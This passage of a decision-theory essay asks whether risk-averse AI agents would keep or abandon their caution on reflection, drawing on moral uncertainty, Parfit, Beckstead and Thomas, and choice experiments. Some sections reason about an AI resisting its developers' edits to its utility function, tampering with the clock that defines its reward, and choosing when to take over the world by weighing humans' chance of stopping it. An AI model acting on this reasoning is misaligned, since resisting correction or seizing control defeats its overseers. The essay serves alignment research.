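Greaves and Ord then show that once the scales are fixed and enough people are at stake, the Total View or a close relative of it prevails over every rival they consider, however little credence it has. That includes rivals on which extra people add less and less value, up to a ceiling. They call this effect *overpowering* and think it could happen in practice. In one illustration, the present generation can give up 0.1% of its well-being to reduce the risk of human extinction by 1 in 100,000. If humanity can otherwise expect to last another million years, the Total View favors the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a view that counts only existing people opposes it. The Total View would then decide the matter even for someone with only about 1% as much credence in it as in the other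 view.

Uncertainty favors the utility function with more at stake, which is not always the linear one. For a CARA agent that can lose money, the CARA function has more at stake when losses are large, because it falls exponentially below zero. Suppose the agent is offered an even chance of gaining $3,000 or losing $1,000. The linear function w/100 values this bet at +10, while the CARA function values it at about −11,000. The agent would refuse the bet unless it was more than 99.9% sure that the linear function was right. Moral uncertainty therefore makes this agent bolder about large gains but extremely cautious about large losses.

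### Choosing a common scale

Economists have long faced a similar problem when comparing different people's preferences. As Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, we can't tell from utility functions alone whether Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Philosophers have proposed several ways to put utility functions on a common scale, and they give very different results for our agent.

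One way to choose the scale is to find outcomes that the two functions seem to value equally. The CARA function and w/100 have the same slope at zero, so they assign the same value to the first cent for an agent with nothing. It seems natural to say that they differ only in how much they value additional money as the agent gets richer, which makes w/100 the right scale.

Another method is to make the gap between the best and worst outcomes the same for both functions. If the agent can never have more than $1 million, the linear function becomes w/1,000,000. If there is no limit, the linear function has no best outcome, so the method doesn't work.

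Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to equalise the variance, which measures how much utility varies across the possible outcomes, because they think this best gives each theory equal influence. Suppose every level of wealth from $0 to $1 million has equal weight. The CARA function is close to 1 across nearly the whole range, so its variance is tiny, and the linear function must be scaled down to about w/41,000,000 to match it.

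| What the two functions share | Linear function | Does the agent gamble on large prizes? |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the first cent | w/100 | Yes, above about $4,500 |
| Range from $0 to $1 million | w/1,000,000 | Not on any prize up to $1 million |
| Variance from $0 to $1 million | w/41,000,000 | Not on any prize up to $1 million |

(In each case, the agent chooses between a half chance of the prize and 40% of it for sure.)

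The last two rows depend on the $1 million limit, so an agent that later found a way to make far more would have to rescale. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a post about joint work with the same three researchers, reports that their search for a principled method failed in a certain sense.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, propose instead that moral theories share a universal scale from the start. Then w/100 and w/1,000,000 are different theories, and the agent can give some credence to each. But if the agent splits its 0.1 credence equally between them, the result is almost the same as giving all of it to w/200, because w/100, the steeper function, contributes nearly all of the total. The agent would stay cautious at large stakes only if it were very confident that w/100 was wrong. Greaves and Ord call theories that inflate the importance of everything "hysterical"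 and think it reasonable to give them very little credence, but there is no reason here to classify w/100 as the hysterical one.

The agent could avoid the problem by acting on whichever theory it finds most likely. It would then always follow the CARA function. But suppose its 0.9 credence in CARA is spread evenly over ten values of α. Each value then has a credence of 0.09, so the linear function, at 0.1, becomes the most likely theory. Greaves and Ord object to this approach partly because the result depends on how one divides up the theories.

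Estimating its values therefore gives the agent no settled reason to adopt linear utility. If the agent has a little credence in linear utility, whether it gambles like a linear agent when the stakes are high depends on how it scales the possible utility functions against each other, and nobody has found a clearly correct way to choose that scale.

### Balancing principles against cases

Nelson Goodman suggested in the 1950s that we justify rules of reasoning by adjusting them to fit the particular inferences we accept, and giving up inferences that break rules we are unwilling to change. John Rawls applied the idea to justice, allowing both principles and judgments about particular cases to be revised, and called the end state *reflective equilibrium*.

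In Scott Alexander's *Tendencies in reflective equilibrium*, Bob thinks ten years in prison is fair for a homeless man who steals $1,000. Asked separately, he thinks five years is fair for a hedge fund manager who steals $1,000,000. When he sees both answers together, he will probably decide that he was prejudiced and change them. He would also be horrified to see the equation that predicted his original answers. An agent that always takes the $40 might react similarly to seeing the formula behind its choices.

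Here is how this could go for an agent whose final goal is saving lives. It can save 10 billion people for certain or take a 51% chance of saving 20 billion, with a 49% chance of saving nobody. It finds three claims plausible:

- Each extra life saved adds the same value.
- It should choose the option with the highest expected value.
- It would be reckless to take this bet.

Any two of these are consistent, but all three aren't, because the bet saves 10.2 billion people in expectation. Suppose the agent considers the claims one at a time and accepts each unless it conflicts with those it has already accepted. The order then decides everything:

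| Claim it considers last, and so rejects | Resulting attitude |
|---|---|
| The bet is reckless | Linear utility in lives |
| Each life adds the same value | Concave utility in lives |
| Maximise expected value | Lives count equally, but a separate rule penalises risk |

An agent that weighed all three claims at once would avoid this dependence on order, but it would drop whichever claim it initially held least firmly. Checking the result afterwards doesn't help much, since the agent will tend to approve of the reasoning that led to its current values, whether it has become linear or stayed concave.

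The principle that lives count equally looks like the strongest reason to give up concavity. If the agent values saving n lives at 1 − e^(−0.01n), the thousandth life it saves counts less than 1/20,000 as much as the first. Although that sounds monstrous, the agent can reply that it treats everyone the same, because it never matters *which* people it saves. Linear utility requires the stronger principle that the value of saving one person doesn't depend on how many others the agent saves. This is plausible too, but someone who firmly believes that the bet is reckless has a reason to doubt it.

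A gentler curve can satisfy nearly all of these judgments. With α = 10^(−10) per life, the thousandth life counts for practically as much as the first, so the agent will follow the equality principle in almost any ordinary rescue. Yet it values the sure 10 billion lives at 0.632 and the bet at only 0.441, so it still refuses to gamble. If people formed the principle by thinking about small numbers, their judgments can't distinguish this function from a linear one. (Cases with tiny chances of vast gains put even more strain on linear utility.)

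Reflection could therefore make an agent much less cautious without making its utility linear in resources. If the AI in Forethought's rebellion example decided on reflection that α should be 10^(−10) per dollar rather than 0.01, the price of its cooperation would rise from $394 to about $39 billion.

The agent may also decide not to make its values consistent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares systematic ethics to fitting a curve to data, where the data are our judgments about cases. Someone who believes in moral truth can say that a simple curve is more likely to be accurate. Carlsmith asks why anyone else should give up a judgment they like to fit a simple curve. They could choose a curve that passes through every judgment, or not fit one at all. He isn't satisfied with the answer that some people happen to want consistency, since that makes consistency one value among many. Alexander,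 faced with Pascal's mugging, suspected that his commitment to being consistent all the time was the weakest part of his reasoning. An agent with this attitude might take the $40 today and the gamble tomorrow without feeling a need to fix its α.

### Goals that need filling in

Petersen uses coherence to answer Hume's dilemma. He argues that an agent can learn its final goal by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. Overall coherence has enough content to guide the agent, but is too formal to be a goal itself.

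He thinks most AIs would need to do this because programmers can't fully specify even a simple-sounding goal. An AI that wants to maximise paperclips has to decide whether to count staples, simulated paperclips, or paperclips 20 nanometers long. We could add that "make paperclips" doesn't specify how a guaranteed thousand paperclips compares with a 50% chance of three thousand. Reflection would mostly be setting the curvature of such an agent's utility function for the first time, rather than revising it.

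Petersen goes on to argue that a superintelligence may well become ethical. Planning requires an agent to cooperate with its future selves. He borrows the case of Hortense, who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, and so books a painful Tuesday operation to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows she will try to cancel when Tuesday comes, so she has to plot against her future self. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future selves and its descendants. Petersen thinks there is also no sharp line between its past selves and its designers, so the AI should treat its designers as earlier stages of the same project and ask what they wanted the paperclips for. It would then find no clear boundary between their goals and everyone else's, and would look for the most coherent way to serve them all.

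The argument is weakest where it moves from an agent's successors to its predecessors. An agent has an obvious reason to make its successors serve its goals, since that helps achieve them, but no similar reason to serve its predecessors' goals. Petersen puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and grants that the argument might not apply to an AI whose goal is simple enough to program directly. A CARA utility function over the balance in one bank account might be that simple.

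If he is right, the revised agent may be surprisingly willing to take risks. Suppose an AI comes to serve 8 billion people, each with CARA utility and α = 0.01, by dividing its resources equally among them and adding up their utilities. Its utility is then also CARA in its total resources, but with α equal to 0.01 divided by 8 billion. The $394 that would have bought its cooperation becomes $394 for each person, or about $3.1 trillion. Although each person is as cautious as the original agent, the AI's utility would be close to linear in its total resources up to many billions of dollars.

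### Learning that the caution came from training

Suppose an AI learns that it prefers the $40 only because its developers rewarded cautious choices. People sometimes give up a passion when they realise they took it up to impress a friend. Should the AI likewise give up its diminishing returns to resources?

If an agent's values are a fixed utility function with diminishing returns to resources, reflecting on where that function came from would not lead the agent to revise it. The origin of a final goal doesn't affect how well any option serves that goal. A linear utility function would also have an origin, so having one is no reason to switch.

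If its values are estimates, the discovery can matter a great deal. Suppose the AI would give the CARA and linear functions equal credence if it ignored its own feeling that caution is right. It reached 0.9 by treating that feeling as evidence, nine times as likely to arise if the CARA function was correct. It now learns that the training would have produced the feeling in any case. The feeling is no longer evidence, so its credence returns to 0.5. With the linear function at w/100, it values the $40 at 0.365 and the coin flip at 0.408, and starts flipping the coin. (With w/1,000,000, it would still take the $40.)

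The reason for the training also matters. If the developers had trained the AI to be cautious because they had concluded, after careful thought, that caution was correct, their choice would be evidence for caution. But Forethought recommends CARA preferences because they make an AI safer to bargain with, and grants that the resulting choices look unwise to humans. An AI that respected human judgment would have a reason to doubt its own preferences if it read Forethought's report.

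If an AI doubts its diminishing returns because they came from training, it has the same reason to doubt its idea that linear utility is a serious candidate, and its standards for what counts as a good argument. If it discards everything that came from training, it has nothing left to reason with.

An agent that balances principles and cases has to consider how much it objects to having values that someone else chose for their own convenience. It might object strongly enough to drop its caution. An agent that followed Petersen's argument would instead treat its designers' wish for a cautious AI as a reason to stay cautious.

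### Whether reflecting agents would agree

If careful reflection led everyone to the same curve, the agent's starting point would matter less. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt it would. Many people today agree on the value of health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any goal, and few people have reflected for long. Forethought compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but may not be after a hundred miles.

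Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and obvious errors in reasoning, and could run billions of simulated reflections, each lasting millions of years. An AI could use the same method to test Sobel's worry that the order of arguments affects the conclusions, by giving copies of itself the same arguments in different sequences. But Forethought argues that if there are no moral facts independent of what people want, correcting mistakes still leaves many *free parameters*, including the exact mathematical form of diminishing returns. Two agents could agree on every fact and still differ over whether α should be 0.01 or 0.001. They could also differ over how to reflect, such as how much weight to give simplicity or how far to move from their starting point.

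Not everyone would follow reflection wherever it led. Forethought, citing an essay by Carlsmith, suspects that many people would see their idealised selves as undesirably alien. Others, like politicians, might want only advisers who took their main convictions for granted. An AI could likewise take its attitude to risk for granted and ask only how a cautious agent should live.

The essay suggests that reflection with the help of superintelligence might make linear views much more common, but it gives no detailed argument for this. It gives a better argument that more resources will go toward satisfying linear preferences even if nobody's values change. As people get richer, their preferences with steeply diminishing returns are largely satisfied, so they spend more on those whose returns diminish slowly or not at all. The same thing happened to the AI whose CARA function had a tiny linear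 term. The preferences people spend more on needn't be noble, since someone might want more and more galaxies as collector's items. Today's billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth would earn at a 5% return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think it less likely than many people do that humans would converge on the same values as one another but not as AIs. Shared human preferences seem too weak to settle so many details, so if humans did converge, the cause would probably be something about the arguments or experiences themselves, which might affect AIs in the same way. MacAskill thinks he is much more likely to end up caring strongly about what happens on a cosmic scale if there is broad convergence. If there is almost none, he expects his values to stay closer to common sense.

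### Preserving the aim of getting values right

The argument for goal preservation rules out such a change of mind if the agent's final goal is the CARA function itself. But if its final goal is to act on the right values, whatever they are, revising its view of what they are serves that goal.

Take the agent with 0.9 credence in the CARA function and 0.1 in w/100, which will soon choose between $4,000 and a half chance of $10,000. Suppose that if nobody interferes, it will first hear an argument that settles which function is right. It can then take the $4,000 if the CARA function is right and gamble if the linear one is, for an expected value of

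0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9

If someone fixed the agent's utility function beforehand as CARA (constant absolute risk aversion), the agent would take the $4,000 in either case, which is worth 4.9. If someone made the function linear, the agent would gamble in either case, which is worth 5.45. The agent therefore resists both edits, much as a Dewey agent would refuse to avoid the gardener.

The choice of scale affects how strongly the uncertain agent resists each edit. With w/1,000,000 in place of w/100, keeping an open mind is worth 0.9005, becoming permanently CARA is worth 0.9004, and becoming permanently linear is worth 0.4505. This agent would strongly resist being made linear, but it would barely object if its developers made its caution permanent.

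## Thought experiments for keeping and for revising diminishing returns

An agent seeking reflective equilibrium must test its principles against particular cases, and its choice of cases can determine which equilibrium it reaches. Some cases make protecting one's present values seem right, or refusing a gamble on a vast payoff seem sensible. Others make diminishing returns look absurd once the numbers are large enough.

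### The nobleman who binds himself

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

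It seems reasonable for her to refuse. She made her promise to the young man, and the middle-aged man is the person he wanted her to resist.

Unlike Gandhi, who refuses the pill to stop his values from changing, the nobleman expects his values to change and makes sure that the change won't affect the land. A cautious agent could do the same. Suppose a CARA agent with α = 0.01 will soon receive $400, and thinks there is an even chance that reflection will have made it linear by then. Someone will then offer to swap the $400 for an even chance of $1,000, which the agent will accept only if it has become linear. The present agent assigns a utility of 0.982 to the $400 and 0.500 to the gamble, so its expected utility is 0.741, the same as from a sure $135. It would pay up to $265 to put the money in a trust that its later self couldn't touch. It could then reflect freely, and this money would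 be safe even if it became linear.

Parfit's defence of the wife assumes that people make promises as particular *selves*, and that someone whose psychology has changed enough is a new self. Only the self that received a promise can release the person who made it. But Beck (1989) points out in *Parfit and the Russians* that Parfit also holds that no self can bind another by its promises. The young man therefore has no right to sign away an inheritance that will belong to his later self. Beck adds that after twenty years the wife may be a new self too, in which case she never made the promise. And if her young husband no longer exists, she is his widow, so there is no longer a wife who could revoke the document.

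If Beck is right, the young man has no special authority over the older one. This doesn't matter to the agent with the $400, which only cares whether the trust leads to an outcome it prefers. It matters more to anyone in the wife's position, such as developers whose AI asks them to refuse any later request to make its utility linear. If the AI later made that request, they would have to decide which version of it to listen to.

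The case is also less helpful about reflection than it seems, because the nobleman's ideals simply fade. Suppose he had instead spent ten years running an estate and learned that peasants given land without tools or credit soon lose it to moneylenders. The young man himself might then have wanted his wife to release him. Or suppose that a young conservative binds himself against the socialist he may become. His wife's refusal to release him seems less admirable, which suggests that we side with the young socialist partly because we like his ideals. An agent that wants to apply the lesson to its own caution has to know whether losing that caution would be more like forgetting something or learning something, and it can't find that out from the story.

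### An ordinary life or a googol years

In her talk on risk-averse AIs, Salamon describes a choice, which she credits to Posner, between a guaranteed happy life in the United States, perhaps much like one's present life, and a 10% chance of a superhuman existence lasting 10^100 years. Apparently most people choose the ordinary life. Salamon says she wouldn't, but she suggests that people who agree with her imagine a 1 in 10^20 chance instead. She thinks that if the odds are made low enough, they will probably find that they are quite risk-averse too.

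People who refuse the 10% chance must value extra years very little once they have enough of them. Suppose the ordinary life has 50 years left, and losing the gamble means dying now. An agent that values y years at ln(1 + y) values the ordinary life at 3.93 and the gamble at 23.0. It would prefer the gamble unless the chance of winning fell below 1.7%. So most people in this example are more cautious than a logarithmic agent.

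The returns don't need to have a ceiling, though. An agent that values y years at the hundredth root of y prefers the ordinary life by 1.04 to 1, but it would take the 10% chance if the superhuman life were long enough. Giving extra weight to bad outcomes, as in Buchak's theory, doesn't easily explain the refusal. With the weighting function r(p) = p² and utility linear in years, the gamble is still worth 10^98 years.

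People may not be responding to the numbers at all. Nobody can picture a googol years, and many people would probably give the same answer about a million. They may doubt that the superhuman being would still be them, or they may just prefer what they already have. We could test the last explanation by telling people that they already hold the 10% chance and will otherwise die tonight, then offering to swap that chance for an ordinary life. If most accepted, as seems likely, attachment to the status quo couldn't be the whole explanation.

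So the choice is decent evidence that people have strongly diminishing returns to years of life, but weaker evidence that they would keep those diminishing returns. Salamon, who has thought about the question more than most, would take the gamble at 10%.

### A chain of good trades

An enormous gamble is easy to refuse when it is offered all at once, but harder when it is split into small steps that each look worth taking. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each trade multiplies the years by ten and lowers the chance of getting them by only 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10^50,000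 years with a probability of less than 1 in 10^21, so its owner will almost certainly die that night.

Here is how far some familiar agents would go, if they could stop whenever they liked:

| Value of y years | Trades accepted | Final ticket |
|---|---|---|
| y | all 50,000 | 10^50,000 years, with a chance below 1 in 10^21 |
| √y | all 50,000 | the same |
| log(1 + y) | about 1,000 | 10^1,000 years, with a 37% chance |
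| 1 − e^(−0.01y) | 3 | 1,000 years, with a 99.7% chance |

For the linear agent, each trade multiplies expected years by 9.99, so it never has a reason to stop. The CARA agent values its third ticket at 0.99696. The fourth ticket works with a probability of 0.99601, and no number of years can be worth more than 1 to this agent, so the ticket is worth at most 0.99601. The agent would therefore refuse it even if the devil offered a googol years instead of 10,000.

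The logarithmic agent stops at a seemingly sensible point only because the prizes grow too slowly. They grow much faster in Yudkowsky's *Lifespan Dilemma*, which he based on an argument by Wei Dai. The agent starts with an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. Each trade replaces a lifespan of L years with one of 10^L years and multiplies the chance of survival by 0.999999. Even the logarithm of the lifespan grows enormously with each trade, so the logarithmic agent accepts them all. After about 2.3 billion trades, its chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10^1,000.

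Beckstead and Thomas show that this problem is general. They call an agent *timid* if it would sometimes pass up a finite increase in a prize, however large, to avoid a tiny loss of probability. They call it *reckless* if it would give up any sure thing for a chance, however tiny, of a large enough prize. An agent that is neither must have inconsistent preferences, because it prefers each ticket to the one before but doesn't prefer the last ticket to the first. Yudkowsky's customer is like this. He pays a penny for the first trade and, after the last one, another penny to get his original 80% chance back, so he ends up where he started but two cents poorer.

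An expected-utility maximiser is timid if its utility has a ceiling and reckless if it has none. The choice in the chain is therefore between utility with a ceiling and utility without one, not between concave and linear utility. An agent that found its timidity intolerable could adopt square-root utility, which has no ceiling, and it would still take a sure $40 over a coin flip for $100.

### What a ceiling costs, and what it costs to have none

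Timid agents make some strange choices. In one of Beckstead and Thomas's examples, a machine has a 10% chance of being activated, in which case it saves 1,000 lives. An engineer can change it so that, if activated, it has a 99% chance of saving 10,000 lives and a 1% chance of saving 999. A second change would raise the 10,000 to 100,000 and lower the 999 to 998. A CARA agent with α = 0.01 per life accepts the first change and refuses the second. It gives up a 9.9% chance of saving another 90,000 people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

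Another of their examples qualifies an advantage of CARA. Forethought notes that CARA agents ignore background uncertainty, but this holds only if the background is independent of the options. Suppose there is a 50% chance that life starts easily. If it does, a distant galaxy already holds 4,000 people, and a project here would create 4,000 trillion more. A rival project would create only 4,000 people, with a probability of 1 in 20 trillion, and only if the galaxy is empty. The CARA agent values the rival project more than 20,000 times as much. Neither project affects the 4,000 people in the distant galaxy, but their existence brings the agent's utility so close to its ceiling that another 4,000 trillion people would add almost nothing.

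Reckless agents have different troubles. The *St Petersburg gamble* gives a half chance of 2 units of utility, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite, although every possible prize is finite. Suppose a linear agent holds one such ticket and can later swap its winnings for a second, unplayed ticket. As Beckstead and Thomas observe, it will want to swap whatever it wins. It would even pay a fee to do so, and it knows this before it plays. So it can foresee paying for a ticket that is no better than the one it has. This gives the linear agent a reason to bind itself in advance, which an agent with bounded utility doesn't have. (If the agent were certain that resources were finite, it would know that nobody could honour such a ticket.)

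The CARA agent has both problems, because its utility is bounded above but not below. It is timid about gains and reckless about losses. For example, it would accept a certain loss of $1,000 to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing $3,800.

Beckstead and Thomas think our horror at the last ticket might be a mistake, because we can't really comprehend such prizes and anyone who received the offer in real life would suspect a trick. They also argue that an agent unsure of its values may have to be reckless anyway. Suppose the agent and every theory it takes seriously maximise expected utility, and the agent never goes against a preference that all the theories share. By a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi, its utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. If one of those functions has no ceiling, the sum has none either,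 and rescaling the functions only changes the weights.

This still doesn't make the agent's utility linear in resources. If the agent divides its credence between the CARA function and the square root, the weighted sum of the two is concave. Beckstead and Thomas also accept that one could treat the result as an objection to handling uncertainty about values in this way.

An agent can keep a ceiling but raise it. Stopping after three trades, with 1,000 years, seems too timid. If the agent lowers α from 0.01 to 10^(−100) per year, it will stop after 101 trades, with a 90% chance of 10^101 years. It must then still refuse a tenfold increase to avoid reducing its chances by 0.1%, but many people might find that much more acceptable than either of the original extremes.

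### Whether a duplicate counts

The calculations so far treat each extra life or year as one more of the same thing. Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* considers lives that are exactly the same. Suppose that we all live in a computer simulation running in 100 identical copies. The copies never communicate, but they stay identical because they run the same program on the same data. The organisation that maintains them has nearly run out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep the last one running until the end of the universe, or it can take a bet with a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all.

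Each option saves one copy on average, so an agent that values copies linearly is indifferent between them. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain, and guesses that most people would too.

Diminishing returns to lives could explain this choice, but so could the view that all lives matter equally and running one life 100 times is still only one life. On that view, the safe option saves everybody and the bet has only a 1% chance of doing so, so even a person with linear utility should refuse the bet. To tell the two explanations apart, we can replace the copies with 100 different worlds, each with its own people. Someone whose utility is linear in distinct lives should now be indifferent, while someone who still prefers to save one world for certain has concave utility in lives.

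Whether copies of a mind count could greatly change an AI's attitude to resources. Suppose an AI wants to create happy minds and has designed the happiest mind it can. If every copy counts in full, the AI can always use more computers to run more copies, so its utility is linear in resources. If extra copies add no value, it needs only enough resources to run one, and must then find new kinds of happy mind to create. Dai points out that most of us see little value in a universe that an AI has filled with copies of a single blissful mind. An AI that started with that view and later came to count every copy in full would go from diminishing to linear returns, even though it had valued distinct lives equally throughout.

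One commenter on Dai's post defends indifference between the two options. The commenter finds indifference more reasonable if somebody else is certain to keep another 50 copies running, and argues that if reality is large enough, there will always be other copies somewhere. But this doesn't show that duplicates count, because someone who thinks they add nothing would be indifferent too. In the commenter's next, more useful test, the organisation switches off all 100 copies and spends the money on having a good time. If duplicates add nothing, this is no worse than the other options, since the 50 copies elsewhere preserve everyone. The commenter thinks it is clearly worse, and if that's right, duplicates must be worth something.

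Pain is perhaps the hardest case for the view that duplicates don't count. Another commenter quotes Bostrom, who finds it implausible that torturing somebody would be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state existed elsewhere. Dai also sees a problem with pushing the view too far. If other branches of a quantum multiverse contain copies of us, we shouldn't much mind dying in this one, yet most of us do. Dai doesn't claim to explain why copies in the next room should make more difference than copies in another branch.

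### Caps, strange physics and endless checking

If an agent's final goal has a definite cap, and the agent protects that goal, we might expect it to want only modest resources. Salamon's example of an AI that wants up to n copies of a genome shows that this depends on the size of n. Suppose the universe has room for 10^60 copies, and the AI can have a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of all of it. Counting only copies up to the cap, it can expect:

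| Cap | With the trillionth | With the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^40 copies | 10^40 | 10^39 | the trillionth |
| 10^60 copies | 10^48 | 10^59 | the gamble |
| 10^200 copies, certain of ordinary physics | 10^48 | 10^59 | the gamble |

The AI starts to gamble once the cap exceeds 10^49 copies. But with the largest cap, even a 10^(−20) chance that strange physics would let it reach the cap has an expected value of 10^180 copies, so the AI turns to physics experiments.

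How risk-averse this makes the AI depends on how quickly the returns to experiments diminish. Suppose the chance of a breakthrough grows with the square root of the resources the AI spends. With 40% of the universe, it has 63% of the chance it would have with everything, so it prefers a certain 40% to an even chance of the whole. But with a trillionth of the universe, it has only a millionth of that chance, so it prefers the 10% gamble. It would take the trillionth only if cutting its resources by a factor of a trillion cut its chance of a breakthrough by less than a factor of ten.

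This bears on Shulman's claim that nearly all utility functions lead to risk aversion about resources. In this example, the possibility of strange physics dominates the AI's choices once the cap is above about 10^80 copies, so only a fairly narrow range of caps, between 10^49 and 10^80, makes the AI gamble for ordinary reasons. But AIs with higher caps are cautious about the most extreme gambles only if experiments have very steeply diminishing returns.

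An agent with no cap on value may never stop experimenting. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants reach the limits of technology and are almost sure that nothing can produce infinite value. They can build a finite utopia or keep looking for infinite value. If they are reckless, they prefer any chance of an infinite prize to the utopia, because they already prefer the same chance of some finite prize to it, and an infinite prize is better still. They would spend nearly everything on the research and continue even as they grew more certain that it was hopeless.

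An AI with a small cap has no use for strange physics, but it may still have a use for vast resources. Bostrom describes an AI that has to make a fixed number of paperclips. Once it has made them, it can never be certain that it counted correctly. It has nothing else to do with its resources, so it builds better sensors, counts again, and looks for flaws in its own reasoning. Each check is worth less than the one before, but as long as it is worth anything, the AI will use whatever resources it can get. Its developers could tell it to stop once it was 99.99% sure. That would make it a satisficer, which might not object if someone removed the instruction.

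Agents with bounded utility can neglect likely possibilities for the same reason. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide centuries of misery. Suppose the value of the world is 1 − e^(−g), where g is the total good in its history. Suppose also that g is 50 if the records are true and 1 if they are false, with a one-in-a-billion chance that they are false. A small benefit to one person if the records are false is then worth as much as the same benefit to about two trillion people if they are true. The agent therefore concentrates on the unlikely case, because in the likely one the world's value is already close to its maximum.

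Limiting an AI's concern for the future can go wrong in a similar way. Salamon considers an AI that cares so much about the next second's reward that it never plans an escape. It might tamper with the clock its designers use to define a second. If the designers found a more robust definition of time, the AI might devote itself to inventing a time machine to return to the moments it cares about most.

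But an agent that wants more resources may still be unwilling to gamble for them. Suppose the AI with the paperclip quota is 99.9999% sure that it has met the quota, and would lose its paperclips if it tried to take over the world and failed. A successful takeover would remove at most a one-in-a-million doubt, so the AI rebels only if the chance of failure is less than one in a million. This makes it very cautious while humans have a realistic chance of stopping it, but once they don't, it will take everything to make sure that it hasn't miscounted its paperclips.

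## Experiments in which people reconsider their choices about risk

Thought experiments don't show what other people would choose, or whether they would choose it again after more thought. Economists have tested this by asking people to choose between more ordinary gambles, pointing out where their choices conflict, and letting them revise.

### Retirement choices before and after revision

In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical retirement investments. The students had to imagine that the amounts shown were the only money they could spend each year from age 65. One choice was in effect between $100,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000 a year.

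Each student made 37 choices, many of which were the same choice in a different format. For example, one screen might offer a 50% chance of $150,000 and otherwise a coin flip between $108,000 and $52,000. Another would list the same amounts with probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%. When a student's choices in two formats conflicted, the student saw them side by side, with a question about whether it made sense for them to differ. The student could then change one choice, both or neither. Students whose preferences formed a circle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, could also rank those options.

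Some students might have changed their answers just because someone asked, so the computer also asked about pairs that already agreed. Among the 237 students who returned two to four weeks later to repeat the exercise, only 1.9% of these questions led to a change, compared with 46.0% for conflicting pairs. Their conflicts, as a share of those possible, fell as follows:

| Type of conflict | First choices | End of second session |
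|---|---|---|
| All conflicts between formats | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Two-stage gamble against the same gamble in one stage | 26.1% | 8.9% |
| Circular preferences | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Later choice depends on also having to turn down a safe option | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The students kept the last type of conflict in their choices. Some planned a different investment for age 50 when they also had to decide whether to pass up a safe investment at 35. An expected utility maximiser would ignore the safe investment once it had passed it up. About as many students chose more risk as chose less, so the conflict doesn't show a general taste for or against risk.

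The students' choices did become slightly riskier overall. In the simplest choices, the share of students picking the riskier option rose by about 0.37 percentage points with each round of revision. That might look like reflection wearing away diminishing returns, but Benjamin and colleagues found no sign that the students' utility functions had changed shape. They estimated each function's *relative risk aversion*, which is 0 for linear utility, 0.5 for the square root and 1 for the logarithm. The typical student started at about 0.67. The estimated change was an increase of 0.5% per round, with a margin of error of nearly 3% either way. (The estimates are too noisy to rule out a moderate shift between the two sessions.)

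The choices could become riskier without any change in the students' utility functions because the gambles were favorable. A student with relative risk aversion of 0.67 values an even chance of $150,000 or $72,000 at about $106,000, so taking a certain $100,000 instead is a mistake. Most students should have accepted most of the gambles, so most of their mistakes were rejections, and correcting them made the students look less risk-averse. By the same estimates, the variance of the random errors fell by about 70%.

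So diminishing returns seem to have persisted, but the method partly assumed that they would. It estimated the logarithm of relative risk aversion, which is defined only for positive numbers, so it could not have assigned anyone linear utility, which means zero relative risk aversion. It could have shown relative risk aversion shrinking towards zero, but it didn't. Students who did better on cognitive tests were less risk-averse and made fewer errors, but this difference between people doesn't show that any of them would become less risk-averse by reasoning better.

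It is harder to say whether the students corrected mistakes or changed their tastes. Of the explanations they gave for their revisions, 45.7% were that they had made a mistake the first time, and 38.4% were that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues count both answers as support for the axioms of expected utility. But students who gave the second answer may have formed new preferences rather than acted more accurately on their old ones, though some may have meant only that they now understood the choices better. The revised choices were also a little more stable. Before revision, 68.1% of choices matched across the two sessions, and afterwards 72.2% did, which suggests that the students were not revising their answers only to look consistent.

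The experiment took about two hours over two sessions. Nobody gave the students an argument for linear utility or asked them to defend their existing utility curves. The experiment therefore shows what happens when people make their choices consistent, which is only a small part of what a reflecting agent might do.

### Letting a rule choose

Making choices consistent can't settle how curved a utility function should be, because linear, square-root and CARA agents all satisfy the axioms. One axiom, *independence*, says that if you prefer one option to another, you should still prefer it when each is mixed in the same proportion with some third option. Suppose you choose between $40 and a coin flip for $100, but there is only a one-in-five chance that the choice counts. You are then choosing between a 20% chance of $40 and a 10% chance of $100. The CARA agent with α = 0.01 still chooses the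 $40, with an expected utility of 0.066 against 0.063, and a linear agent still chooses the $100. Many people choose the $40 in the original choice but the $100 in the second, which violates independence. If they decide that this was a mistake, they can fix it by taking more risk in the first choice or less in the second.

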